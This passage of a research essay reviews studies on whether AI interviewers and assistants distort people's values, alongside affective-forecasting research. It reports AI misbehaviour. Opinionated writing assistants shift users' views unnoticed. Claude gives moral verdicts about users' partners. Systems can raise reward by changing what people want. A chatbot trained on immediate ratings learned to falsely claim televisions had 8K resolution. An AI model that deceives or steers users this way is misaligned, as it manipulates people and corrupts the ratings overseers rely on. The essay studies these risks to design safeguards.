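These results conflict less if we separate three effects of reflection. It can help people notice a contradiction, bring certain considerations to mind, and give them reasons they didn't have before. Studies of conflicting choices mostly concern noticing contradictions, while a neutral chat about a dilemma may mainly bring considerations to mind. Arieli's exercise probably did that and also gave people new reasons.

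Suppose the father talks with an assistant at midnight before deciding whether to keep playing. He may notice that his plan to finish the game conflicts with his plan to be asleep by half past twelve. He may start thinking about his children because the assistant mentioned the morning. Or he may learn that losing even one night's sleep tends to make people more irritable. In any of these cases, he might turn off the game and say that his family comes first. An interviewer who asked him right then would record the same value each time.

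As with IRDA, a measurement some weeks later and a comparison group would help to distinguish these effects:

- If the conversation removed contradictions, each person's answers should agree better with one another and with their own later answers. The group's average priorities need not move, because people can resolve the same conflict in different ways.
- If it only changed what was salient, the average should move towards whatever the conversation dwelt on, then return to that of the comparison group.
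- If it supplied convincing new reasons, the average should still differ weeks later, and people should be able to say what those reasons are.

Rahman and colleagues' experiment shows why a comparison group is needed. People who had talked with a chatbot were still somewhat more focused on themselves in the third round than in the first, but the control group had drifted in the same direction by about as much. Repeated questionnaires or practice in giving advice may have caused the shift in both groups. Without the control group, it would have looked like a lasting effect of the conversation.

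Measuring values after a delay is just as necessary. If Arieli and her colleagues had measured values only on the day of their exercise, its effect would have looked much like that of the ten pictures. A delay of a few minutes is too short to distinguish a lasting change from a passing one, particularly if people have read about someone else's problem in between.

Even a lasting difference from a comparison group could come from persuasion rather than learning. Arieli's students may have discovered that they cared about others more than they had realised, or they may have talked themselves into a view the researchers wanted them to hold. The review describes a debriefing at the end of these experiments, but no later measurement of whether people still endorsed their new priorities.

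## Evidence that the interviewer can steer the answer

The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had instructions to stay neutral, and the shift they caused had largely faded by the next task. Other researchers have made an AI system favor one side to see whether people follow it and whether they notice.

### Writing with a model that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and had hidden instructions to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

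People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also influenced participants' answers to a survey they filled in afterwards without the assistant. In that survey, 45% of the favourable assistant's group said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The two assistants shifted answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations in opposite directions.

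Haste explains only part of the effect on people's writing. Participants who spent four to six minutes on their posts still leaned towards the assistant's side. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed said its suggestions were unbalanced. When the researchers asked people after the task what they had thought beforehand, the assistant had slightly affected those answers too (by 0.14 standard deviations). So an interviewer can't fully trust the reply to "Is that what you thought before we talked?" as a check for steering.

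*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later paper reporting two experiments with 2,582 people, found that telling people about the assistant's bias before or after they wrote did not reduce its influence. The assistant also influenced people more than the same suggestions did when shown as static text, partly because it led them to include its views in their own writing. Something similar could happen in an interview when a participant answers in words the chatbot has just used.

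Jakesch and colleagues studied opinions about social media, a topic on which few people have entrenched views, and measured them within the same session. Such opinions are also much easier to give up than the values people live by. But influence on moral questions can last longer than a session. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements did so for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so they could not have used these impressions to tell which one was trying to influence them.

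The neutral chats in that experiment were about an unrelated topic. They show that talking to a chatbot doesn't by itself change moral judgements, but a neutral conversation about the dilemma still might. Teng and colleagues measured verdicts on moral questions, and someone can change a verdict while keeping the same value priorities.

### Approving an answer one never gave

The moral graph interview relies on participants to reject a card that misrepresents them. Psychologists have studied how well people perform this kind of check. In what they call choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has swapped the result of their choice, and often go on to explain a choice they never made.

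In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve moral statements on a paper survey, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated abstract principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard's back and exposed reversed statements underneath, with "forbidden" changed to "permitted". Their ratings stayed the same, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to support it. The experimenter then asked participants to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings.

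Participants caught 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting people who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Most participants (69%) missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People still missed nearly a third of the reversals when their original rating was 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, and those who described their moral opinions as strong caught no more of them than other participants did.

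This makes approval much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a chatbot writes an accurate card for 80% of participants, who accept accurate cards 95% of the time. If people also accept half of the wrong cards, which is roughly how often they accepted reversed statements in the park, then

P(accurate, given accepted) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 0.88

Approval has raised the chance that a card is accurate from 80% to only 88%. Overall, 86% of participants would approve their cards, close to the 89% who felt well represented in the moral graph trial. So approval can be that high even when one card in five is wrong.

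The true acceptance rate for wrong cards could be higher, because a card that is only slightly off should be harder to catch than a reversed statement. It could also be lower, because people in the park saw their own pen mark next to the statement, which gave them unusually good reason to trust it. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of altered answers in a paper version of the trick but 41% in a second experiment with a different procedure. One possible explanation is that people suspect a computer error more readily than a change to a paper form. People who know that chatbots make mistakes may also read their cards more suspiciously.

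It is less clear whether accepting a false answer changes what people think. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign so that the answers supported the opposite camp. Participants detected at most 22% of the changes, and some then shifted their voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried a similar procedure in Argentina and found no such shift. Participants there were also less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change, which suggests they retained some sense of their original view.

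*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that found lasting change. According to an online summary, 1cademy's *False Beliefs and Confabulation's Lasting Effects on Political Attitudes*, the effect lasted at least a week and was larger among people who had given arguments for the false answer than among those who had only acknowledged it. If that is right, an interviewer who shows someone a wrong card and then asks why this value matters to them could make the mistake last.

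### Asking Claude for a verdict

In these experiments, researchers chose the slant and participants had no say in it, but people who use an assistant at home often ask for its opinion. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and Claude models classified the conversations.

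One of their categories, "value judgment distortion potential", covers conversations in which a user hands moral judgements to the assistant, whose values could then replace the user's own. A conversation scores "none" if the assistant helps the user clarify their values and offers several perspectives. It scores "moderate" if the user regularly asks the assistant to judge right and wrong, for example "tell me if I'm a good person", and "severe" if the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant.

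In a summary of the study, Anthropic puts the severe form at about 1 conversation in 2,100, the moderate form at 1 in 210 and the mild form at 1 in 70. At 100 million conversations a day, a volume Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, the severe form would occur about 48,000 times a day.

The most common targets were people in the user's life. In one group of severe cases, users repeatedly asked about a romantic partner, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and told the user to leave. It rarely asked what the user thought love or commitment required. Almost all users in this category had asked for a verdict, and few disputed it.

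These figures measure opportunities for steering rather than steering itself, because a user may ask for a verdict and then ignore it, or may already hold the values behind it. Sharma and colleagues found no case in the main sample where a user had clearly adopted a value judgement at odds with their own values. However, they could detect such a case only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who had fully adopted the assistant's view and no longer saw a conflict.

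The category would also miss subtler influence. A chatbot that asks balanced questions and still shifts people's priorities, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, would presumably be rated "none". The classifications are rough too. Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for value distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when the conversation contained signs that distortion had actually happened, partly because the classifier counted expressions of regret as one of those signs. Training a model on these ratings could still reward it for giving verdicts, because users tended to approve of the conversations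 with potential for distortion at the time.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether training would push a model this way. They wrote 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, such as a direct answer to a moral question the user had asked the model to decide, and generated 32 replies to each. They then used one of Anthropic's preference models, a kind of reward model, to pick the best reply. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as the full set of replies. This suggests that the preference model does not favor such verdicts the way users do, but that training on it would do little to correct a model that gives them.

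### How a system can gain by changing what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why this problem is hard to train away. In the usual mathematical model of AI training, a system takes a series of actions and tries to collect as much reward as possible, according to a fixed function. Carroll and colleagues let that function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which can change over time, partly because of what the system does. A designer then has to decide which version of the person should judge each action. With a_t for the action at step t, three of the possible objectives for a period of H steps are

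- initial reward: the sum of R(θ_0, a_t), judged by the person at the start
- real-time reward: the sum of R(θ_t, a_t), judged by the person at each step
- final reward: the sum of R(θ_H, a_t), judged by the person at the end, looking back

Suppose the father's assistant can do one of two things each evening, help him get to bed or talk up his video game. At first he rates an evening of help at +5 and an evening of game talk at −10. One evening of game talk is enough to change him, and from then on he rates game talk at +10 and help at 0. These are the totals over five evenings:

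| Who judges | Help him to bed every evening | Talk up the game every evening |
|---|---|---|
| The father at the start | 25 | −50 |
| The father on each evening | 25 | 30 |
| The father at the end, looking back | 25 | 50 |

Under real-time reward, talking up the game scores 15 points lower than helping on the first evening and 5 points higher on each later one. The totals tie after four evenings, and from the fifth on the assistant scores higher by changing the man. Under final reward, changing him scores higher even if there is only one evening, because he has already changed when he rates it. He never gives a false rating, but the assistant satisfies him by making him easier to satisfy.

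Carroll and colleagues compare common forms of RLHF to final reward, because labellers judge answers after reading them. An answer that flatters or misleads labellers can therefore get a high rating by changing how they judge it. A values interview that ends with the participant approving a card has the same structure. The moral graph chatbot was only given written instructions, but training an interviewer to maximise approval would reward it for leading people towards whatever they would readily accept.

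Letting the original person judge gives the right answer in the table, but it would also hold people to values they have good reason to outgrow. An assistant that served the mother from the earlier example by her first standards would keep helping her make her son obey, long after she had come to care more about his judgement. Initial reward also doesn't rule out influence, because serving someone's present ambition can turn them into a person who hates the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet and would be miserable once he became one.

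A more cautious rule allows influence only if every version of the person would rate the outcome at least as highly as what would have happened had the system done nothing. This rule protects the father, since his original self objects to the game talk. It would also block the mother's discovery if her earlier self disapproved of where it led. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence people would object to or is so cautious that the system can hardly do anything.

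Good and bad influence can look the same in the mathematics. If we replace the game with daily exercise, which the father dislikes at first and later enjoys, every number in the table could stay the same, but many people would now want the assistant to change him. The two cases differ in whether he would accept his reasons for changing if he saw how the change came about, and the ratings don't measure that.

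Carroll and colleagues' proof concerns an ideal optimiser, so it is not evidence that current assistants behave the same way. A system can learn only the kinds of influence that fit within the period it is trained on. A system trained on single replies may learn to flatter, but it has little chance to learn how to influence someone over a month.

User memory could either worsen or reduce this problem. It gives an assistant a record of which answers a person tends to approve of, which makes agreeing with them easier. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone to mislead them. But Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model that remembers a user's values could be less likely to distort them, for instance by reminding the father of what he said about his children in January. Their study examined conversations one at a time, so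 its data can't show which effect is stronger. To find out, researchers would have to give an assistant the same requests with and without a stored profile and compare how often it agrees when it shouldn't.

### Defences

Since warnings failed in the writing experiments, a values interview probably needs safeguards that work even when participants don't notice they are being steered. None of the five safeguards below has strong direct evidence that it works in values interviews, but the experiments give some idea of what each could do.

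A research team could test for steering by using two interviewers with opposed leanings, one inclined to ask about duty and the other about freedom, and distrusting any value that depended heavily on which one a person had met. Jakesch and colleagues in effect ran this experiment, and their two groups ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Because people were assigned to an assistant at random, that gap directly measures steering. The leanings have to be opposed by design. Using several commercial models would not be enough, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards personal focus in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. The method works better for groups than for individuals, because a second interviewer meets someone whom the first has already influenced.

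A script of fixed questions stops the interviewer from adapting its questions to the answer it expects. Static suggestions influenced writers less than a live assistant did, which is some indirect support for using a script. Rahman and colleagues fixed only the opening question and still found a shift, but the models were free to choose what they said next. A full script would remove that freedom, but it would also rule out useful follow-up questions. It would not be neutral either, because a question about what someone's heart wants favours feelings no matter who asks it. But everyone would get the same push, and critics could read the script to see what it is.

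If every line on a card had to cite the participant's own words, the Christian woman in the moral graph trial could have seen that "loyalty and blessing" did not come from her. Yun and colleagues showed participants the evidence from their chats, which helped some of them catch bad inferences, such as the one drawn from a cheap kebab. It did not stop the man who read a fluent explanation from giving up his rating for national security. The card should also include the chatbot's questions, because the woman sometimes only repeated what the chatbot had just put to her, and a quotation without the question would hide that.

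Participants in the moral graph trial could ask for changes to their cards, and Klingefjord and colleagues treat participants' satisfaction as evidence that the cards are legitimate. But editing only fixes errors that people notice, and in the park most people missed at least one complete reversal, although correcting it would have been easy. The software also has to act on the correction, which it apparently did not do for the Christian woman. Having people write a sentence or two about what matters to them before they see the card would probably be safer, because they would have something to compare it with, but no study described here has tested this.

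**Delayed confirmation.** Asking again later is the best supported of the five defences, at least against passing influence, since the shift in Rahman and colleagues' experiment was no longer detectable one task later. It is a poor defence against deliberate persuasion. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's influence lasted two weeks, so an interviewer who waited only a few days would have recorded it as the person's stable view.

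How the interviewer asks may matter as much as when. People can lose track of what they first said. When participants in *Self-delivered misinformation* didn't notice that someone had altered an answer, they moved it towards the altered version 68% of the time on a later memory questionnaire. They changed only 19% of unaltered answers. But in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, most people could still give a rating consistent with their original one, whether or not they had noticed the swap. If the original view often survives, an interviewer is more likely to recover it by asking an open question first and showing the card afterwards.

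## Follow-up studies of predicted and lived satisfaction

To learn whether acting on a value turns out as people expected, researchers have to record what people expect from a choice or an event, then ask them how it turned out once they have lived with it. Asking about the value again some weeks later only shows whether they still hold it.

### Predicting a feeling

Affective forecasting means predicting how one will feel after a future event or choice. People usually predict correctly whether they will feel good or bad. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues note in *Immune Neglect* (1998) that most of us know a weekend in Paris will be more enjoyable than gallbladder surgery. People are worse at predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last, and they tend to overestimate both. Psychologists call the combined error the impact bias.

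One cause of these forecasting errors is focalism, which means concentrating on the event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. In an example from Wilson and Gilbert (2005), football fans who imagine their team winning a big game think about the game and forget about deadlines at work and the car that needs fixing. Another cause is that people neglect how quickly they adapt. They get used to good things, and they feel better about bad ones by rationalizing them, for instance by deciding that the partner who left was never right for them. Gilbert and colleagues call this rationalizing the psychological immune system. People usually don't notice it, so they don't allow for it in their forecasts.

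The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) also lists projection bias, people's tendency to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. The father absorbed in his video game at midnight may assume that finishing it will seem just as worthwhile at six the next morning.

Gilbert and colleagues compared forecasts with experience in three real settings, on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

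| Event | Forecast | Reported by people who had lived through it |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after a breakup | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| First five years after being refused tenure | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| First five years after getting tenure | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| One month after one's candidate for governor lost | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| One month after one's candidate won | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The errors were larger for bad events than for good ones. Students without a partner predicted almost exactly how happy they would be six months into a relationship, and the small gap for voters whose candidate won could easily be due to chance. The professors' long-run forecasts were also about right. They predicted 5.0 for the sixth to tenth years after a refusal, and colleagues refused that long ago reported 5.2. The professors expected to recover, but more slowly than their colleagues had.

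In the first two settings, though, the people making forecasts weren't the ones who had lived through the event. Students who had never had a breakup may have been those who would take one hardest. Only seven of the professors had lost a tenure decision in the previous five years. The election study followed the same voters throughout, but the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 a month later, and the paper gives the number whose candidate lost as 10 in one place and 15 in another. The study does offer some evidence of adaptation. Voters who had opposed George W. Bush predicted that their rating of his promise as a governor wouldn't change, but it rose from 2.9 out of 7 before the election to 3.6 a month afterwards, when he hadn't yet taken office.

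Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert published a cleaner test in 2003, using a university housing lottery that assigned students to dormitories at random, so happier people couldn't choose the nicer ones. Students expected to be much happier in some dormitories than in others, but a year later those in sought-after and unpopular dormitories were about equally happy.

When the researchers asked directly what makes people happy, the students said that social life mattered more than buildings. They were right, but when they predicted their happiness in each house, they gave far more weight to physical features. In a second experiment, the researchers traced part of this error to the way people compare options. Social life varied little from house to house, so students focused on what did vary and neglected what they had said mattered more.

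### Whether the question causes the error

In most forecasting studies, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general some time afterwards. Later, the researchers ask those people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that many people misunderstand the first question. A Republican who is asked to imagine that Obama has won, and then to predict how happy he will be in general, may reasonably think the researcher wants to know how he will feel about Obama's win. The researcher would then compare his forecast of his feelings about the win with his report of his general happiness, and the two could differ even if he could predict both perfectly.

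Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students who preferred Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, the students predicted how they would feel in the days after an Obama victory. After he won, half rated how happy they were in general and half rated how happy they were about the result. On the general question, McCain's supporters were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted, and Obama's supporters were 0.48 standard deviations less happy. On the question about the result, McCain's supporters had predicted their feelings accurately, and Obama's supporters had slightly underestimated how happy they would be.

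The students' predictions correlated with their later ratings at 0.89 for the question about the election result and 0.30 for the general question. The 0.89 correlation overstates how well the students knew themselves, because it pools supporters of the winning and losing sides. Anyone can foresee that the winners will be happier about the result than the losers, and that difference alone produces a high correlation.

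In a second study, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had understood the question. Between 75% and 81% of those who had been asked about their happiness in general thought it meant their happiness about the election. The researchers tried to prevent this misunderstanding in a third study. Before predicting their general happiness after an exam, some students predicted how they would feel about the grade and said whether it would affect their overall mood. These students made more moderate forecasts than the others. They predicted a happiness of 5.1 out of 9 for a disappointing grade, compared with 4.3 among other students, and 7.4 for a surprisingly good one, compared with 8.4.

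Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected mainly to a meta-analysis in the paper they were answering, which had found little overestimation when researchers asked about the event itself. They said it left out many studies that contradicted this claim, miscoded others, and combined conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. They also argued that the paper's experiments could be explained differently. People who expect an event to affect them strongly will focus on it, and may therefore interpret any question about the future as a question about that event. On this view, people misread the question because of this focus, known as focalism, so the misreading doesn't explain the bias away.

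Levine, Lench and colleagues replied to criticism of their 2012 paper in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). Students who rated the election as more important to them were no more likely to misread the question, which counts against the focalism explanation. The argument over coding is harder to settle. For studies that asked about the event straight away, the original meta-analysis put the average bias at about zero. Wilson and Gilbert's recoding gave 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. With only seven studies in that group, a few coding decisions could change the average considerably. Even with much of the recoding, Levine and colleagues still found a larger bias when researchers asked the general question after a delay.

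Levine and colleagues also ran a new experiment, based on one of Gilbert's, in which people read a newspaper article about a child's death. People who had seen only a summary predicted how bad they would feel after reading it, averaging 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Those who read the article averaged 4.3 immediately afterwards, 3.4 after answering some questions about the writing, and 2.9 after watching a neutral video for two minutes. Levine and colleagues consider the forecast accurate for the first rating because the difference wasn't statistically significant, although it was in the usual direction of overestimation. The later ratings could also support Wilson and Gilbert, because the distress faded within minutes and the forecasts didn't reflect that.

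Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness. Clarifying the question reduced that error but didn't remove it. In later field studies of exam grades and the 2016 US presidential election, people predicted how strongly they would feel about the event better than how often they would have those feelings or what their overall mood would be. So a woman can probably predict fairly well how she would feel when she thought about having missed her daughter's graduation, but her answer is a much poorer guide to how happy she would be on an ordinary day the following spring.

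### Comparing choices with how life went

People don't always choose what they expect to make them happiest. In 2012, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones described pairs of options to people and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier. In one scenario, a job paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another paid $140,000 and left time for six. Across all the scenarios, the two answers agreed more than four times in five, but the disagreements were systematic. For example, people were more likely to choose the better-paid job than to think it would make them happier. Their expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness.

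The choices were hypothetical, so nobody worked the long hours. Still, the study makes it hard to treat every choice as a forecast of happiness. Someone who takes the $140,000 job may have misjudged how tired he will be, or he may expect to be tired but want the money for his children's education.

Steven Levitt, also an economist, studied real decisions. He set up a website where people who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as leaving a job or a partner, could toss a virtual coin. More than 20,000 tosses followed, and he surveyed people two and six months later. Those who had made an important change were happier than those who hadn't, but that comparison proves little, because people with better prospects may be more willing to leave. The coin gets around this problem, since it fell at random and many people did what it told them. Levitt could therefore estimate the effect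 of a change as

(average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of people made a change after heads and 40% after tails, and that the heads group was 0.1 points happier on average. If the coin affected happiness only through the decision, the difference came entirely from the 10% of people whose decision it changed, so they gained an average of one point. For important decisions, Levitt found that people who got heads, the result that favored a change, were happier six months later, and he concluded that people may be too cautious when making them.

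Fear of loss might explain some of that caution. Most people refuse a fifty-fifty bet unless they could win about twice what they could lose. In Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues' *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error*, people expected losses to affect them more than gains would, but the difference was smaller when they actually won or lost. They overestimated how much they would dwell on a loss and underestimated how readily they would explain it away.

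Levitt's result applies only to people so undecided that a coin could sway them, and it isn't evidence that someone with no doubts about their marriage should leave it. The participants also volunteered, and those who regretted following the coin may have been less willing to answer a survey about it.

Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow (2020) studied the effects of giving up Facebook. The typical user in their study wanted about $100 to stay off it for four weeks. From those willing to do so for $102 or less, the researchers randomly chose some and paid them to deactivate their accounts before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. The people who deactivated reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, and knew less about the news. After the month, they used Facebook roughly a fifth less than the comparison group,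 and the price they wanted for giving it up again had fallen by up to 14%.

The lower price suggests that some people had overestimated what they would miss. But the price fell only a little, so most participants still wanted a substantial payment after trying life without Facebook. That could be habit, but they may also have used Facebook for things that a question about mood doesn't capture, such as following a cousin's life in another country. The experiment left out the people who would have demanded the highest price, and they may have had the most to lose.

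Odermatt and Stutzer (2022), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs*, compared home buyers' predictions of their life satisfaction five years later with the satisfaction they then reported. The sample was 800 German adults who took part in an annual survey, according to a news summary, OrthoAtlanta's *Happiness From Home Buying Is Often Fleeting, Study Shows*. Buyers who had moved mainly for the sake of the purchase overestimated their long-term gain in satisfaction on average. The error came mostly from people with extrinsic goals, such as money and success, which people pursue largely for what they bring. People's values may therefore affect how well they predict the results of acting on them, although the buyers with extrinsic goals could have differed from the others in many ways.

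### From a value to a plan

These studies make it harder to decide what an assistant should do with the results of a values interview. Suppose a father has said, sincerely and repeatedly, that he wants to be patient with his children. He now wants to buy a house with a garden outside the city because he imagines long afternoons there with them. If the move adds an hour and a half of driving to his day, he may come home less patient than before. In that case, the interviewer recorded his value correctly, but the father misjudged how the move would affect his patience. Asking him to reflect further on how much patience matters to him wouldn't correct that mistake, and might even make him keener on the house.

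Hsee and Zhang (2004) theorize that people are likely to overpredict the difference in experience between a salary of $60,000 and one of $70,000, or between a house of 3,000 square feet and one of 4,000. They are less likely to do so for the difference between an interesting job and a tedious one, or between walking to work and having to drive. When choosing, people see the two houses side by side and notice the extra thousand square feet. Afterwards they live in only one and have nothing to compare it with, but they notice a tedious drive every morning.

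Raters who help train chatbots also compare options side by side. A rater may prefer the longer of two replies because the other looks thin next to it, while a user who receives only the shorter one wouldn't feel anything was missing. The theory concerns choices between jobs and houses, so researchers would have to test whether it applies to chatbot replies.

An assistant could reduce the problem by asking separately what people care about and what they think would bring it about. People have some authority on the first question, but their answer to the second is a prediction, which the assistant can check against evidence. If a father is considering a move out of the city, for example, the evidence could include how parents who made that move spend their afternoons. The assistant shouldn't necessarily overrule him, since it may know less about his children than he does, but it could ask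 him to describe a normal weekday in the new house from the moment he wakes up. In forecasting studies, having people think through their other activities in this way reduced focalism.

The values cards from the moral graph interview could be useful in follow-up studies, though their designers don't stress this use. A card lists what a person attends to when living by a value, so he can look for these things after a decision. If the father's card included "moments when I listen to the end of a story without checking the time", an assistant could ask him six months after the move whether he had had more of them.

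### Ratings given after the outcome

Developers can also use hindsight in training. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from a weakness in RLHF. When someone rates a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation, the rating depends on how they expect the advice to work out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. A chatbot that makes people too optimistic will therefore get better ratings. In the paper's terms, the usual method rewards foresight value and the proposed one rewards hindsight value:

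foresight value = expected benefit, given what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, given what a separate model of the world predicts

In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a rater judges a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. A language model simulates what the person would decide and what would happen next, because waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful. In the training runs, another language model acted as the rater. A chatbot can raise foresight value, the satisfaction predicted before the outcome is known, by misleading someone. But the world model that simulates the outcome isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can raise hindsight value, the satisfaction judged afterward, only by leading people to decisions that work out better.

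The main test used a shopping chatbot that had information on three products' features, which the customer couldn't see. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature the customer needed scored −1. Buying one with the feature scored the lowest price for a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable television was available for $400 scored 0.8.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, the simulated customers became more satisfied as training went on, but their actual benefit fell below zero. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the chatbot told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

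Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way. Satisfaction ratings at the end of the conversation barely distinguished the two, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. After buyers learned what they had actually bought, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, measured as the share of buyers who wanted to return the product, was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. Average benefit was −0.16 with the first and 0.43 with the second.

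This is good evidence that people's ratings improve once they know the facts, but it is less informative about their values. The researchers gave participants their requirements, and participants weren't spending their own money. They could also learn in a moment whether a television had 8K resolution, whereas the father might need a year to find out whether a house had made him more patient. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages and a long horizon would need a more elaborate simulation.

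A simulation would also have to predict his feelings, which people do poorly. Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the world model don't give the chatbot an incentive to deceive anyone, because the chatbot can't influence those errors. But they could still lead to bad advice. A language model trained on many hopeful accounts of moving to the country may overestimate how much he would enjoy the garden, just as he does.

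Real hindsight is also biased, because people who are stuck with an outcome often come to like it. Bush's opponents came to like him more before he took office. Similarly, someone may rate poor advice highly after six months because his psychological immune system has made the result seem better.

Hindsight ratings also don't address the problem Carroll and colleagues described, in which a system changes what a person wants. The mathematics in *RLHS* assumes fixed preferences and corrects only for mistaken beliefs. If an assistant had talked the father into wanting more of his video game, he would rate the assistant highly even knowing the full outcome.

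### When satisfaction is the wrong judge

A choice that leaves people less happy than they expected isn't always a mistake, though all of this assumes it is. A man might give up work to look after his wife, who has dementia, and rate his satisfaction with life at 5 out of 10, down from 8 before she fell ill. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to talk people like him out of caring for their wives.

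Levine and colleagues argue in their 2013 reply that average mood can be the wrong guide even where nobody makes a sacrifice. Years after a child's death, parents may feel extreme distress only when they think about it, and their general happiness may be much the same as before. Nobody would conclude that they can stop keeping their other children out of traffic. Tiberius's theory holds that a life goes well when a person fulfils values that suit them. It could also count the husband's life as going well in one important respect, though how well his life goes overall would depend on whether he can fulfil his other values too.

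The fall from 8 to 5 has three possible explanations. He may have made a forecasting error, if he cared for her at home to stay close to her and did not foresee that she would stop recognizing him. He may have held a mistaken value, if he thought a good husband never lets strangers help and now sees this as pride. Or the value may never have been about feeling good, if he expected to be exhausted and would do it again.

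His present satisfaction is the same in all three cases, so asking about it more often won't distinguish them. Researchers would have to ask him at the start what he values, how well he expects the choice to serve that value, and how he expects to feel. Later they would ask how he feels, whether the choice has served the value, and whether he still holds it.

| Reading | Satisfaction against forecast | Has the choice served the value? | Does he still hold the value? |
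|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting error | Lower | Less than he expected | Yes |
| Mistaken value | Lower or as expected | Yes | No, and he can say what he had missed |
| Value not about feeling good | As expected | Yes | Yes |

Answers will often be mixed. If a participant is more miserable than he expected, but the choice has served the value and he still holds it, he mispredicted his mood, and that error may not affect whether he chose rightly. Someone who drops a value may also have changed without having been mistaken, so it matters whether he can say what the old value left out.

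Researchers have to record the forecast before the choice, because a man who says after two years that he always knew how hard it would be may be right, or he may be making the best of a decision he can't undo. They could also compare people who chose a situation with people who landed in it by chance, as in the housing lottery. If both groups endorse it equally, they may just have got used to it. Another check would be to give people a break from the situation. During a month of paid help at home, the husband could find out whether he missed the caring or only felt guilty about having stopped, much as the Facebook users found out what they missed.

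Odermatt and Stutzer's data come closest to this design because they cover people's life goals, forecasts and later satisfaction. Researchers could begin to distinguish the three readings by also asking those buyers whether the house had served their goals and whether those goals had changed.

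## How to test whether a method has found stable values

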